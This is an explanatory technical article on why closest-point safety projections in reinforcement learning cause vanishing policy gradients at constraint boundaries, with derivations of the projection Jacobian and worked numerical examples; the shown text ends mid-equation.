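# Vanishing gradients when a safety projection puts an action on a constraint boundary

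## How a safety projection fits into policy learning

A safety projection is a computation that sits between a learned controller and the machine it controls. If the controller outputs an action outside the safe set, the projection replaces it with the nearest safe action; otherwise it passes the action on unchanged. Researchers have tried these projections on robot arms, drones, cars and power systems, where one bad command can break hardware or hurt someone.

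The projection can also slow or stall training, although the machine stays safe throughout. Many training methods improve a controller by computing how the quality of the executed action depends on the controller's parameters, and the projection can set some or all of that derivative to zero. This is the zero-gradient effect, which many papers call the "zero-gradient problem".

### Policy, reward and critic

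The controllers in question come from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for learning to make sequences of decisions. In the basic set-up, as Murphy lays it out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent interacts with an environment step by step. For a robot arm, the state x might hold the joint angles and velocities, and the action u the motor torques. The policy π is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Each action moves the system to a new state and yields a reward r, a single number that scores the step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the future rewards and counts later ones for less:

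g = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

With only a few possible actions, one could estimate the return of each and pick the best. But torques and speeds vary continuously, and dividing their ranges into steps does not help much. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints. Even three settings per joint make 2,187 combinations, and fine control needs far more than three.

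Their solution uses a second network, the critic q(x, u), which estimates the return from taking action u in state x and following the policy from then on. The critic is a smooth function of the action, so its gradient ∇u q gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the estimated return. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training the policy as following the critic's gradient to a local maximum. Methods that train a policy (the "actor") and a critic together are called actor-critic methods. The critic is needed only during training.

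The algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, DDPG, repeats four steps:

1. The policy outputs an action for the current state. The algorithm adds random noise, so that the data also cover actions the policy would not output by itself, and sends the result to the system.
2. A memory called the replay buffer stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. On a random batch from the buffer, the algorithm adjusts the critic so that q(x, u) moves closer to r + γ q(x′, π(x′)), the reward just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state x′. Slowly changing copies of both networks supply that target, which keeps the training stable.
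4. The algorithm adjusts θ so that the policy's action moves in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises.

Everything that follows turns on the last step. Its formula is the deterministic policy gradient:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ πθ(x) · ∇u q(x, u) ], with u = πθ(x).

Here J is the expected return and E is an average over states. The formula follows from the chain rule. Murphy explains that the change in value per change in the parameters equals the change in the action per change in the parameters, times the change in value per change in the action. This product vanishes if either factor does.

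A deterministic policy outputs one definite action for each state. A stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution instead, say a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and draws the action from it. The usual gradient for stochastic policies looks different:

∇θ J = E[ Ψ(x, u) · ∇θ log πθ(u | x) ].

The factor Ψ scores the sampled action, for instance by the critic's estimate, and the update makes actions with high scores more probable. This formula does not differentiate the critic with respect to the action. Murphy notes that a single score carries less information than a vector of slopes. Some algorithms sample actions at random but still use the critic's slope. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, writes each action as a differentiable function of the state and some noise, so the critic's slope enters the update. The zero-gradient effect therefore depends less on whether a policy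 is random than on whether its update sends a derivative back through the action.

### The safe action set and the closest-point projection

The simplest way to discourage unsafe actions is to penalise them in the reward. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) tried this in *OptLayer* on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They trained it for 15,000 episodes under four collision penalties. At a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because a quick collision after reaching the target just started a new episode. At 1,000, it stayed near its starting pose and did not move to the targets. The two penalties in between gave similar rewards, but the larger one halved the number of collisions. Under all four penalties, the arm learned from collisions, which are much less tolerable on an industrial robot than in a simulator.

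A hard constraint avoids the tuning problem if it is stated correctly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) distinguishes the constraint that must hold now, such as "no contact with the wall", from the safe action set, which contains the actions in the current state after which the controller can still guarantee the constraint at all future times. Requiring a safe action is stricter, because a walking robot can be well clear of a wall but already moving too fast to stop. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) applies this stricter requirement in a safety filter for a four-legged robot. Before the filter passes a command, it predicts a braking manoeuvre and checks it at 20 future instants against 120 laser distance readings, which makes 2,400 conditions in all.

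Given a safe action set, the closest-point projection Φ solves a small optimisation problem at every time step:

Φ(x, u) = the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖², subject to s(x, v) ≤ 0.

The inequalities s(x, v) ≤ 0 describe the safe action set in state x. The input u is the proposal, the action that the policy outputs before any correction. The solution ū = Φ(x, u) is the executed action, which the system receives. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, and the safe actions form the rectangle |u1| ≤ 1, |u2| ≤ 2. A proposal of (0.5, 1) lies inside the rectangle, so the projection leaves it unchanged. A proposal of (3, 0) lies outside, so the projection moves it to the nearest point in the rectangle, (1, 0).

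The safe set should be convex so that the nearest point is unique. In a convex set, the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this a mild assumption, because engineers commonly fit a convex shape such as a polytope inside the true safe set anyway. The fit excludes some safe actions but gives a problem that a solver can handle in real time.

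*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts methods with hard guarantees into three groups by what they do to the action. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for any safe one, such as a random draw or an emergency manoeuvre, regardless of how close it is to the original. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses. Projection changes an unsafe action to the closest safe one.

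### Where safe sets come from

Some limits are given in advance. A manufacturer specifies a maximum joint speed, which is the same in every state. A limit on joint position depends on the state, because a joint five degrees short of its stop may turn at most five degrees further in the next step. Pham and colleagues write both as linear inequalities on the action. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) also uses given limits in its tests: a bicycle station holds at most 35 bikes, a network link carries at most 50 packets per second, and the torques of a two-joint robot satisfy u1² + u2² ≤ 0.05.

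Other safe sets require a model of how the system moves. A control barrier function h gives each state a safety margin, positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The filter admits an action only if the margin does not shrink too fast:

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate of change of the margin and α fixes how quickly the system may approach the edge. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, this condition is linear in the action too, and the projection becomes a quadratic program, a standard problem with fast solvers. The catch, as Krasowski and colleagues note, is that a suitable h can be hard to find, especially among moving obstacles.

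Safe actions can also be defined using a control invariant set, a region of states where at least one available action always keeps the system inside the region. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in the region. Predictive control relaxes this condition slightly. It searches for a sequence of actions that respects the constraints and ends in such a region, then executes the first action. All these guarantees depend on the model covering everything the real system might do, including under disturbances.

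### Why the projection runs during training

A projection can also be added to a trained policy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) says projection-based filters are attractive partly because they intervene only when needed and work with any policy without retraining. Still, there are two good reasons to include the projection from the first training step.

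One reason to enforce the constraints during training is safety. A policy that learns by trial and error takes its worst actions early, and on a physical robot or a live network those actions can cause harm. Lin and colleagues therefore require the constraints to hold throughout training as well as evaluation.

The other reason to train with the projection is performance. Gros and colleagues show that a policy whose training ignored the projection may do worse than necessary once the projection is switched on, because the safe action nearest to a good unsafe action need not be the best safe action. A policy that trains with the projection may adapt to it, provided that the training signal is not lost as it passes back through the projection.

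### Two ways to attach the projection

There are two places to put the projection in the learning loop. In a sketch, with the arrows showing how information travels:

```
Projection in the policy
  acting:    state → network → proposal → projection → executed action → system
  learning:  network ← projection ← critic's slope at the executed action

Projection in the environment
  acting:    state → network → proposal → [ projection → executed action → system ]
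  learning:  network ← critic's slope at the proposal
```

Both versions send the same kind of action to the machine, but they differ in what the learning algorithm treats as the policy. When the projection is part of the policy, which Markgraf and colleagues call SP-RL, it is the policy's last layer. The critic learns the value of executed actions, and training differentiates through the projection. Pham and colleagues built an early layer of this type in 2017, a solver for quadratic programs made entirely of differentiable operations. Cinun and Hu's filter for the four-legged robot is a current example. The critic evaluates the executed action, the policy update uses the filter's exact derivative, and the same filter stays on after training.

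With projection in the environment, or SE-RL, the projection belongs to the unknown system on the other side of the brackets. The critic learns the value of proposals, and any influence of the projection has to show up in the data. The learning algorithm itself needs no change, so whatever theoretical guarantees it had remain valid. The two arrangements lose information in different places, but only projection in the policy puts the projection's own derivative into the update. For a deterministic policy the chain-rule product then has three factors:

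∇θ J = E[ ∇θ πθ(x) · ∇u Φ(x, u) · ∇ū q(x, ū) ].

The new middle factor is the Jacobian of the projection, the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposed action.

### One dimension: the projection as a ReLU

Lin and colleagues, who brought the zero-gradient problem into the discussion of reinforcement learning with action constraints, introduce it with the smallest possible example. The action is a single number and must not be negative. The nearest non-negative number to a positive proposal is the proposal itself; for a negative one it is zero. The projection is therefore

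Φ(u) = max(0, u),

which is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function familiar from the inside of neural networks. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

Suppose the critic's estimate in some state is q(ū) = −(ū − 2)², so the best action is 2, which is safe. If the proposal is 0.5, the executed action is also 0.5. The critic's slope there is 3 and the projection's slope is 1, so the update pushes the proposal up towards 2. If the proposal is −1, the executed action is 0. The critic's slope at 0 is 4, an even stronger signal to increase the action, but the projection's slope at −1 is 0. The product of the two slopes is therefore 0, and the update from this state leaves the parameters unchanged. A slightly higher proposal, say −0.9, would still produce an executed action of 0, so the critic's estimate would not change.

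The policy may still escape the vanishing gradient by chance, because one network serves all states and an update computed from other states can shift the proposal in this one. This becomes less likely as the problem affects more states. Lin and colleagues expect the problem to be worst early in training, when an untrained network's proposals tend to lie far outside the safe action set. They warn that most of the collected samples may then be wasted.

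In one dimension, the projection cancels the whole gradient because there is no other direction to move in. With more dimensions, it cancels only the part perpendicular to the boundary, so the proposed action can still move along the boundary. Designers of new methods still work around this loss. *SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, replaces the exact projection with a softened one during training, on the grounds that near the boundary "the projection removes normal sensitivity", where "normal" means perpendicular to the boundary.

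As long as the safe action set is correct, the projection keeps every executed action safe, even when the policy receives no gradient. In the example, the system receives 0, an allowed action, however negative the proposal and however long training stalls. The stall only hurts performance, because 2 would have been a better action in that state.

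## Why the projection's derivative removes the normal direction

In the ReLU example, the derivative of the projection was either 1 or 0. For an action with d components, the derivative is a d × d matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in component i of the executed action per unit change in component j of the proposal. The policy update multiplies the critic's gradient by this matrix.

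### One flat constraint

Take a safe action set with a single flat boundary, the set of all actions v with nᵀv ≤ b. The constraint normal n has length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary and points outward. The scalar product nᵀv measures how far v reaches in the direction of n. A proposal u outside the set overshoots the boundary by the distance nᵀu − b, and the nearest safe action lies straight back along the normal:

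Φ(u) = u − (nᵀu − b) n.

The derivative of this expression with respect to u is

∇Φ(u) = I − nnᵀ for proposals outside the set,
∇Φ(u) = I for proposals inside it.

The identity matrix I leaves every vector as it is, and nnᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along n. If g is the critic's gradient at the executed action, the gradient that reaches the proposal is therefore

(I − nnᵀ) g = g − (nᵀg) n.

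Multiplying g by I − nnᵀ removes its normal component and leaves the rest unchanged. Neither b nor u appears in I − nnᵀ, so the multiplication removes the same component whether the proposal is just outside the boundary or far outside it.

If a constraint limits only one component, such as the speed of one joint, the network receives no gradient for that joint. A constraint that ties several components together can instead reverse the sign of the gradient for one of them. Suppose two data flows share a link that carries at most 50 packets per second, the limit that Lin and colleagues use in their network tests. The rates must satisfy u1 + u2 ≤ 50, so n = (1, 1)/√2. Suppose also that the proposal exceeds the limit and the critic's gradient is (−1, −3), which means the critic's estimate would rise if both flows slowed down. The Jacobian turns this gradient into (1, −1), so the update raises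 the first flow's proposed rate even though the critic's gradient for that flow is negative. Lowering both proposed rates by the same small amount would have no effect, because the total would still exceed 50 and the projection would still cut it to 50. The update can therefore only shift capacity from one flow to the other.

Robots that share a load are coupled in the same way. In its simulations, *SAGE* applies one projection to the combined commands of three carriers, nine numbers in all. A single safety condition can involve several carriers, in which case the direction that the Jacobian removes mixes their commands.

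### The rectangle example

In the rectangle |u1| ≤ 1, |u2| ≤ 2, let the critic's estimate be

q(ū) = −(ū1 − 0.5)² − (ū2 − 1)².

The best action, (0.5, 1), lies inside the rectangle and has value 0. The first proposal is again (3, 0), and its executed action (1, 0) has value −1.25. The critic's gradient there is (−1, 2), which points towards a smaller u1 and a larger u2. The constraint normal is (1, 0), so the Jacobian is

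```
I − nnᵀ  =  [ 0  0 ]
            [ 0  1 ]
```

and the policy receives (0, 2). The table follows the proposal when each update moves it by a quarter of the gradient received and nothing else moves it.

| Update | Proposal | Executed action | Critic's gradient | Gradient received | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | −1.25 |
| 1 | (3, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.50 |
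| 2 | (3, 0.75) | (1, 0.75) | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | −0.31 |
| 3 | (3, 0.875) | (1, 0.875) | (−1, 0.25) | (0, 0.25) | −0.27 |
| limit | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.25 |

The second component reaches its best value, while the first stays at 3. Training stops with the executed action at (1, 1), although the critic's gradient there still points into the rectangle and a better action is half a unit away.

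A vanishing gradient is sometimes correct. If the best action were (2, 1), outside the rectangle, the critic's gradient at (1, 1) would be (2, 0). The action (1, 1) would then be the best safe action, and training should stop there. Losing the normal component does harm only when that component points inward. The policy receives a gradient of (0, 0) whether the component points inward or outward, so that gradient alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

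### Several constraints at once

Now let k constraints be active, with linearly independent normals, meaning that no normal is a combination of the others. Put the normals in the rows of a matrix A and the limits in a vector b. The executed action v satisfies Av = b, and the correction u − v is a combination of the normals, u − v = Aᵀμ. Solving these two equations gives

Φ(u) = u − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Au − b),

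∇Φ(u) = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

For a single normal of length 1, AAᵀ equals 1 and the formula reduces to I − nnᵀ. *SAGE* states the same Jacobian for its safety filter. This Jacobian holds as long as a small change in the proposal leaves the same constraints active.

For an action with d dimensions and k independent active constraints, the Jacobian has rank d − k, which is the number of independent directions that the projection does not remove. If an arm has seven joints with a speed limit on each, and a proposed action breaks three of the limits, the rank is 4. In three dimensions with two active constraints, the only remaining direction is along the edge where the two faces meet, whatever the angle between them.

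At a vertex of the safe action set, at least d constraints hold with equality. If d independent constraints are active, the projection's Jacobian has rank zero. In the rectangle, the proposal (3, 3) exceeds both upper limits and projects to the corner (1, 2). The matrix A is the identity there, so the Jacobian is the zero matrix. The critic's gradient at the corner is (−1, −2), and both components point back into the rectangle, but the policy receives (0, 0), so the executed action's value stays at −1.25.

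The projection maps a whole region of proposals to each corner. Suppose that proposals can range over the square |u1|, |u2| ≤ 4, which has an area of 64. The rectangle covers 8 units, or one eighth of the square, and the full gradient passes there. The strips next to its four sides cover 32 units, where one component of the gradient disappears. The remaining 24 units, three eighths of the square, project to the four corners, and no gradient passes there. An untrained network does not spread its proposals evenly, so these shares don't predict how often each case will occur, but they show that losing the whole gradient is not a rare special case, even with two components.

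A proposal can also drift into such a region during training. If the best action in the example is instead (0.5, 2.5), just above the rectangle, and the proposal starts again from (3, 0), the surviving component of the gradient pushes the proposal upward until it passes u2 = 2. Both constraints are then active and the updates stop. The executed action is the corner (1, 2), with value −0.5, whereas the best safe action, (0.5, 2), has value −0.25.

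Markgraf and colleagues show this behaviour in a navigation task where a point mass must reach a goal behind an obstacle. They trained a critic for one fixed state, then took 50 gradient steps on the policy's action. With the projection inside the policy, the action made no progress along the normal and got stuck on a vertex of the safe action set.

When d = 1, every boundary point behaves like a vertex, and the projection removes the whole gradient. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a pendulum driven by a single torque. More runs failed to converge, which they attribute to this loss of gradient.

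### The geometric cause

The formulas reflect a simple fact about nearest points. For a boundary point ū of a convex safe action set, the normal cone contains every vector n with

nᵀ(v − ū) ≤ 0 for all safe actions v.

The normal cone at a boundary action ū contains the directions that lead away from the whole safe set. On a flat face or a smooth boundary, these directions form a single ray, the outward normal. At a vertex, they fill a wedge between the normals of the adjoining faces. Markgraf and colleagues prove that all proposals of the form ū + ζn, with ζ > 0 and n in the normal cone, project to ū. The system therefore receives the same action for each of these proposals, so the transition probabilities and the reward are also the same. They call this action aliasing.

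In the rectangle, the projection maps (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1) to (1, 1), so moving between them has no effect on the system or the reward. When the projection is in the environment, the critic evaluates proposed actions and would ideally be flat along this line. When the projection is in the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, so the zero derivative along the line comes from the projection's Jacobian instead.

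The Jacobian is therefore correct. Moving the proposal along the normal does not change the value of the executed action, so the slope in that direction is exactly zero, and a more accurate solver would produce the same result. The gradient lacks information about safe actions on the other side of the boundary because no infinitesimal change to the proposal can reach them.

Mathematicians call this map the "metric projection". In *Strict Fréchet Differentiability of the Metric Projection Operator in Hilbert Spaces*, Li (2023) proves the vertex case without using the formula in A. The derivative is zero throughout any open region of proposals that all project to the same point. This result also covers corners where the formula fails, such as the tip of a four-faced pyramid. Four normals in three dimensions cannot be linearly independent, so (AAᵀ)⁻¹ does not exist, but every proposal in the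 interior of the wedge above the tip still loses its whole gradient.

Li also lists two general properties of projections onto convex sets. The projection never increases the distance between two points, and

(Φ(u) − Φ(w))ᵀ(u − w) ≥ ‖Φ(u) − Φ(w)‖²

for any two proposals u and w. Together they confine the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, its stretch factors, to the range from 0 to 1. A sufficiently small step along the received gradient can therefore leave the executed action unchanged, but it cannot make the critic's estimate worse. Individual components may change sign, as with the two data flows, while the step as a whole still improves the estimate or does nothing. The zero-gradient effect slows or stops learning without reversing it, provided that the critic's gradient is right.

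### Curved boundaries

On a flat face, the components along the boundary survive intact. On a curved boundary they shrink too. The standard example is a ball of radius r around the origin, such as a limit on the overall size of an action. A proposal outside the ball keeps its direction and loses its excess length:

Φ(u) = r u/‖u‖.

With û = u/‖u‖ for the direction of the proposal, the Jacobian is

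∇Φ(u) = (r/‖u‖)(I − ûûᵀ).

Li proves the same expression for spaces of any dimension, including infinite-dimensional ones. The second factor removes the normal direction, as before. The factor r/‖u‖ is new and multiplies everything that remains. For example, if the proposal is four times the radius from the ball's center and moves sideways by a small distance, its projection onto the ball moves by a quarter of that distance.

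The two-joint robot of Lin and colleagues has the torque limit u1² + u2² ≤ 0.05, a disc with a radius of about 0.22. The projection passes on 22% of the tangential gradient for a proposal of length 1 and 11% for a proposal of length 2. Each update moves such a proposal along a tangent, slightly further from the centre, so the fraction passed on shrinks a little more each time.

For other smooth shapes, the factor depends on how sharply the boundary bends in each direction. According to *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians* (2026), it is

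1/(1 − tκ),

where t is the distance from the proposal to the boundary and κ is the signed curvature in the direction concerned. The formula goes back to Leobacher and Steinicke's *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of the Projection onto Differentiable Manifolds* (2018), which obtains the curvature from the shape operator, a linear map that records how the normal turns as one moves along the surface. The sign needs care. With an outward normal, κ is zero or negative on the boundary of a convex set. For the ball it is −1/r, so the factor becomes r/(r + t), which equals r/‖u‖.

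The same factor applies to flat faces, curved surfaces and corners. It is 1 for a flat face, which has an infinite radius of curvature, close to 0 for a corner rounded with a small radius, and 0 for a sharp corner. Rounding a corner therefore does little for distant proposals. If the rectangle's corner became an arc of radius 0.1, the proposal (3, 3) would lie about 2.37 from the arc's centre and would receive roughly 4% of the gradient's tangential component and still none of its normal component.

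### The general formula from the optimality conditions

In practice the safe action set often has no closed-form projection, and a numerical solver finds the executed action. The Jacobian is available all the same, by implicit differentiation. At the solution v, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions hold. These equations link the proposal, the executed action and one multiplier μᵢ for each active constraint. The multiplier is a non-negative number that measures how hard the constraint has to pull the proposal back. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system for the small changes dv and dμ that follow from a small change du in the proposal:

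H dv + Aᵀdμ = du

A dv = 0

The rows of A are now the gradients of the active constraints at v. The matrix H is I plus the sum of the constraints' second derivatives, each multiplied by its μᵢ. By the second equation, however the proposal changes, the executed action can move only in directions that keep the values of the active constraints fixed. These directions are perpendicular to the normals. Markgraf and colleagues use a software layer that does this differentiation automatically when the gradient passes back through the policy.

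Gros and colleagues solve the system explicitly. Let the columns of N be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the null space of the active constraints, the set of all directions perpendicular to their gradients. The Jacobian is then

M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ.

Nᵀ acts first and discards the normal components. The middle factor then rescales the rest according to the curvature, and N turns the result back into an action. For flat constraints, H = I, so M = NNᵀ, which equals I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. For the ball, with the constraint written as ½(‖v‖² − r²) ≤ 0, the conditions give 1 + μ = ‖u‖/r. Then H = (‖u‖/r) I, and M contains the factor r/‖u‖ found above. In the vertex case, where the active constraints block every direction, Gros and colleagues set N to zero.

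Their result requires linearly independent constraint gradients and a second-order condition that makes the solution locally unique. It also extends to projections based on predictive control, which optimize a whole plan and can include a term for the later steps in the objective. That term contributes to H and so changes the rescaling, but N still removes the normal directions.

Gros and colleagues present M as a correction, because an update that leaves it out ignores what the projection will do to the next proposal and so generally follows a biased gradient. A year later, Lin and colleagues described the same matrix as an obstacle to learning. The two findings are compatible, since an unbiased gradient can still carry too little information to train on. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, zero gradient occurs when the proposal lies outside the safe action set and no small change in the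 policy's parameters changes the executed action. Strictly, this covers only complete loss of the gradient, as in one dimension or at a vertex. At (3, 0) in the rectangle, a small change in the parameters can still move the executed action up or down. Later authors, including Markgraf and colleagues, use the term for any loss of rank.

A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding a combination of fixed vectors, called generators, with each coefficient between −1 and 1. Engineers like zonotopes because they require little computation. The rectangle is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 2). Walter and colleagues prove that, for zonotopes, the Jacobian has full rank d if the proposal is safe and lower rank otherwise. They assume that the projection is differentiable at the proposal and that strict complementary slackness holds, meaning every constraint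 that holds with equality has a positive multiplier.

A generator with a coefficient of 1 or −1 has reached its limit and cannot contribute to a small movement of the executed action. The Jacobian is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the other generators span. The correction from the proposal to the executed action is perpendicular to that space, so the space has at most d − 1 dimensions. For the proposal (3, 0), the coefficients are 1 and 0, so only the second generator can contribute and the Jacobian keeps only the vertical direction. For (3, 3), both coefficients are 1 and the Jacobian is zero. Walter and colleagues list the rank as d − 1 in their summary of the method's properties, but the theorem proves only that it is at most d − 1, and at the corner it is 0.

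### Proposals exactly on the boundary

The Jacobian jumps from I to I − nnᵀ as the proposal leaves the safe action set, and it is not unique exactly on the boundary. For example, at the proposal (1, 0) on the right side of the rectangle, moving the proposal inward moves the executed action by the same amount, while moving it outward leaves the executed action unchanged. The slope along the normal is therefore 1 on the inner side and 0 on the outer side. Similarly, Li proves for the ball that one-sided derivatives exist in all directions at every point of the sphere, but no single matrix reproduces them all.

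The same ambiguity arises outside the set, on the border between proposals that project to a face and those that project to a corner. The proposal (3, 2) projects to (1, 2), where both limits hold with equality, but the limit on u2 has a multiplier of zero because the proposal does not exceed it. Such a constraint is called weakly active, and strict complementary slackness rules it out. Decreasing u2 in the proposal changes the executed action, but increasing it does not.

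Gros and colleagues argue that one can disregard these cases, because the states in which a constraint is weakly active have zero measure: a state drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never hits one. For computing an average gradient, that is enough. A program still needs a definite answer if the case does arise, and Walter and colleagues accept any element of the Clarke subdifferential. This set contains the limits of the Jacobians at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. At (1, 0) it consists of the matrices

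```
[ s  0 ]
[ 0  1 ]     with s between 0 and 1.
```

The critic's gradient (−1, 2) then becomes (−s, 2). If s = 0, the proposal moves up along the boundary, as it would from outside. If s is larger, the proposal also moves inward and receives the whole gradient from the next update on. A proposal that gets inside by other means also receives the whole gradient. At (0.99, 0), for example, the critic's full gradient (−0.98, 2) reaches the policy, whereas at (1.01, 0) the projection removes the first component.

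## Where the signal is lost under different training methods

The zero derivative is an exact property of the function that training maximises. Once the projection is in place, that function is no longer the critic's estimate q(ū) but the composition

f(u) = q(Φ(u)),

which projects a proposal and then evaluates the result. In the rectangle example, f equals q inside the rectangle. To the right of it, where u1 > 1 and |u2| ≤ 2, the first component of the executed action is always 1, so

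f(u) = −0.25 − (u2 − 1)²,

and u1 has dropped out. Beyond the corner (1, 2), f is constant at −1.25.

The function q has a single peak, which gradient ascent on q would reach from anywhere. The composition f has the same peak, but also a ridge beyond each side of the rectangle. On the right-hand ridge, where u2 = 1, f is −0.25 and no nearby proposal has a higher value, so gradient ascent stops at this local maximum. The ridges beyond the top, left and bottom sides have values of −1, −2.25 and −9. The regions beyond the four corners are plateaus, where ascent cannot start. Walter and colleagues note that the projection keeps the optimisation "stuck indefinitely" if the reward's gradient is parallel to the normal.

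### Where the best action lies

How much a stall hurts performance depends on where the best action is, meaning the one with the highest value among all actions, safe or unsafe.

If the best action lies inside the safe action set, the stall reduces the reward. The proposal (3, 1) leads to the executed action (1, 1), whose reward is 0.25 lower than that of the best action (0.5, 1). Balancing tasks are typically like this. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks of Markgraf and colleagues, the safe region is centred on the equilibrium that the controller should reach, so good actions are mostly safe.

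If the best action lies exactly on the boundary, say at (1, 1), the critic's gradient there is zero, so there is no normal component to lose. The executed action is already the best one.

If the best action lies outside the safe set, say at (2, 1), the executed action (1, 1) is the best safe one, and the stall loses no reward in that state. For a concave value function on a convex safe action set, this holds exactly when the critic's gradient at the executed action lies in the normal cone. On a flat face, the gradient must be zero or point straight out, while at a corner it can point anywhere in the wedge between the two normals. A stall at a corner can therefore lose reward even when the best action is outside. For example, with the best action at (0.5, 2.5), the proposal drifted until the executed action was (1, 2). The critic's gradient there is (−1, 1), which is not in the wedge, and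 the stall loses 0.25 in reward.

A single task can also switch between the cases. In the building-control task of Markgraf and colleagues, a policy controls a battery and a heat pump, and the reward combines comfort with electricity cost. The best action may be safe or unsafe, depending on whether comfort or cost matters more at the time.

The gradient does not bring the first component of the proposal back from 3 to 1 in any of the three cases. Even if the executed action is optimal, the policy still relies on the projection. Suppose the best action is (0.5, 1) and engineers later relax the limit on u1 from 1 to 2. The projection then maps the proposal (3, 1) to (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The value falls from −0.25 to −2.25 because the policy never learned to keep u1 within the original limit without the projection.

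*CBF-RL* (2025) shows such reliance in simulated navigation among obstacles and walls. It compares a policy trained with a safety filter alone to one trained with the filter and a safety term in the reward. The filter-only policy did well with the filter running but "degrades markedly without it". This experiment does not isolate the effect of the projection's derivative, because any method that scores only executed actions gives the policy no incentive to propose actions closer to the set. *SAGE* describes the same dependence as a failure to internalise repeatedly active constraints.

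### How other states can move a stalled proposal

A network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update computed in one state changes the proposals in others. For a small step of size α, the change in the proposal for state x is approximately

Δu(x) ≈ α · average over x′ of K(x, x′) · ∇uΦ(x′) · g(x′),

where g(x′) is the critic's gradient at the executed action in state x′ and K(x, x′) = ∇θπ(x)ᵀ ∇θπ(x′). The matrix K measures how strongly the two states' proposals depend on the same parameters. If the Jacobian is zero in state x, that state contributes nothing to the average, but its proposal can still move.

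Take a policy with a single parameter, u = θx, and the limit |u| ≤ 1. At θ = 3, the proposal in state x = 1 is 3 and has stalled. In state x = 0.2 the proposal is 0.6, which is safe, so the full gradient arrives. What happens next depends on the best action in this second state:

- If it is 0.1, training lowers θ. Once θ falls below 1, the proposal in the first state is safe too, and its own gradient returns.
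- If it is 0.5, θ stops at 2.5 and the first proposal stays outside.
- If it is 0.8, θ rises to 4 and pushes the first proposal further out.

The second state can therefore free the stalled proposal, but only by coincidence, because its gradient contains no information about what would be better in the first state. If the proposals in all states have lost their whole gradient, none of them moves.

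The same coupling exists between the components of one action. At (3, 0) in the rectangle, the policy receives the gradient (0, 2). If the network's two outputs share hidden layers, an update that raises u2 will usually also change u1, in a direction that depends on the current weights.

### The same optimum for both attachments

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value function for projection in the environment is also optimal for projection in the policy (Theorem 1). Where the projection is placed therefore doesn't change what the training methods could achieve at best.

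The policy turns a state into a proposed action, the projection turns the proposal into an executed action, and the system returns a reward and a next state. The proof compares treating the projection as part of the policy with treating it as part of the system. For the same parameters, the states and rewards have the same probabilities either way, so every proposal policy has a safe counterpart of equal value.

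No safe policy can beat all of these counterparts. Projection leaves safe actions unchanged, so if a better safe policy existed, using it as the proposal policy would produce the same actions. It would then beat the optimal proposal policy when projection is part of the environment, which is a contradiction.

The theorem concerns the best attainable value, not how training reaches it. Markgraf and colleagues themselves say it offers limited practical guidance, because training with continuous states and actions rarely finds an optimal policy.

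### Deterministic policies with the projection in the policy

Here the update explicitly contains the projection's Jacobian, so the gradient loses its component normal to the constraint boundary whenever the proposed action is outside the safe set, and a better critic does not restore it.

Exploration noise does not help directly either. An algorithm such as DDPG adds noise to the actions it sends to the system, and some of the noisy actions may land inside the rectangle and receive higher rewards. The critic then learns that the interior is better. But the policy update uses the policy's proposal without the noise, and the Jacobian at that proposal is unchanged, so what the critic has learned does not reach the policy.

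This critic has trained only on executed actions, so its estimates outside the safe action set have no meaning, as Markgraf and colleagues point out. Its gradient at the proposed action therefore cannot be used to bypass the Jacobian.

New methods still use this arrangement. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy's last layer projects the network's output onto a state-dependent convex set, and policy gradients pass through that layer. The constraints are linear in the action, so if the layer projects to the closest point, its Jacobian is the one for flat faces.

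### Deterministic policies with the projection in the environment

If the projection belongs to the environment, the update has no Jacobian, and the critic evaluates the proposal itself. But aliased proposals, those that project to the same action, have the same value. Markgraf and colleagues call the result a "flat-lining critic" and prove it in their Lemma 3 from the equation

q(x, u) = E[r + γ v(x′)].

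Here v(x′) is the state value, the expected return from state x′ onwards, which does not depend on the action just taken. For two aliased proposals, r and x′ have the same distributions, so the two values of q are equal. Their advantages, q minus the state value, are therefore equal too.

With exact critics, the two attachments even give the same gradient. The critic for the environment version must satisfy

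q_env(x, u) = q_pol(x, Φ(x, u)),

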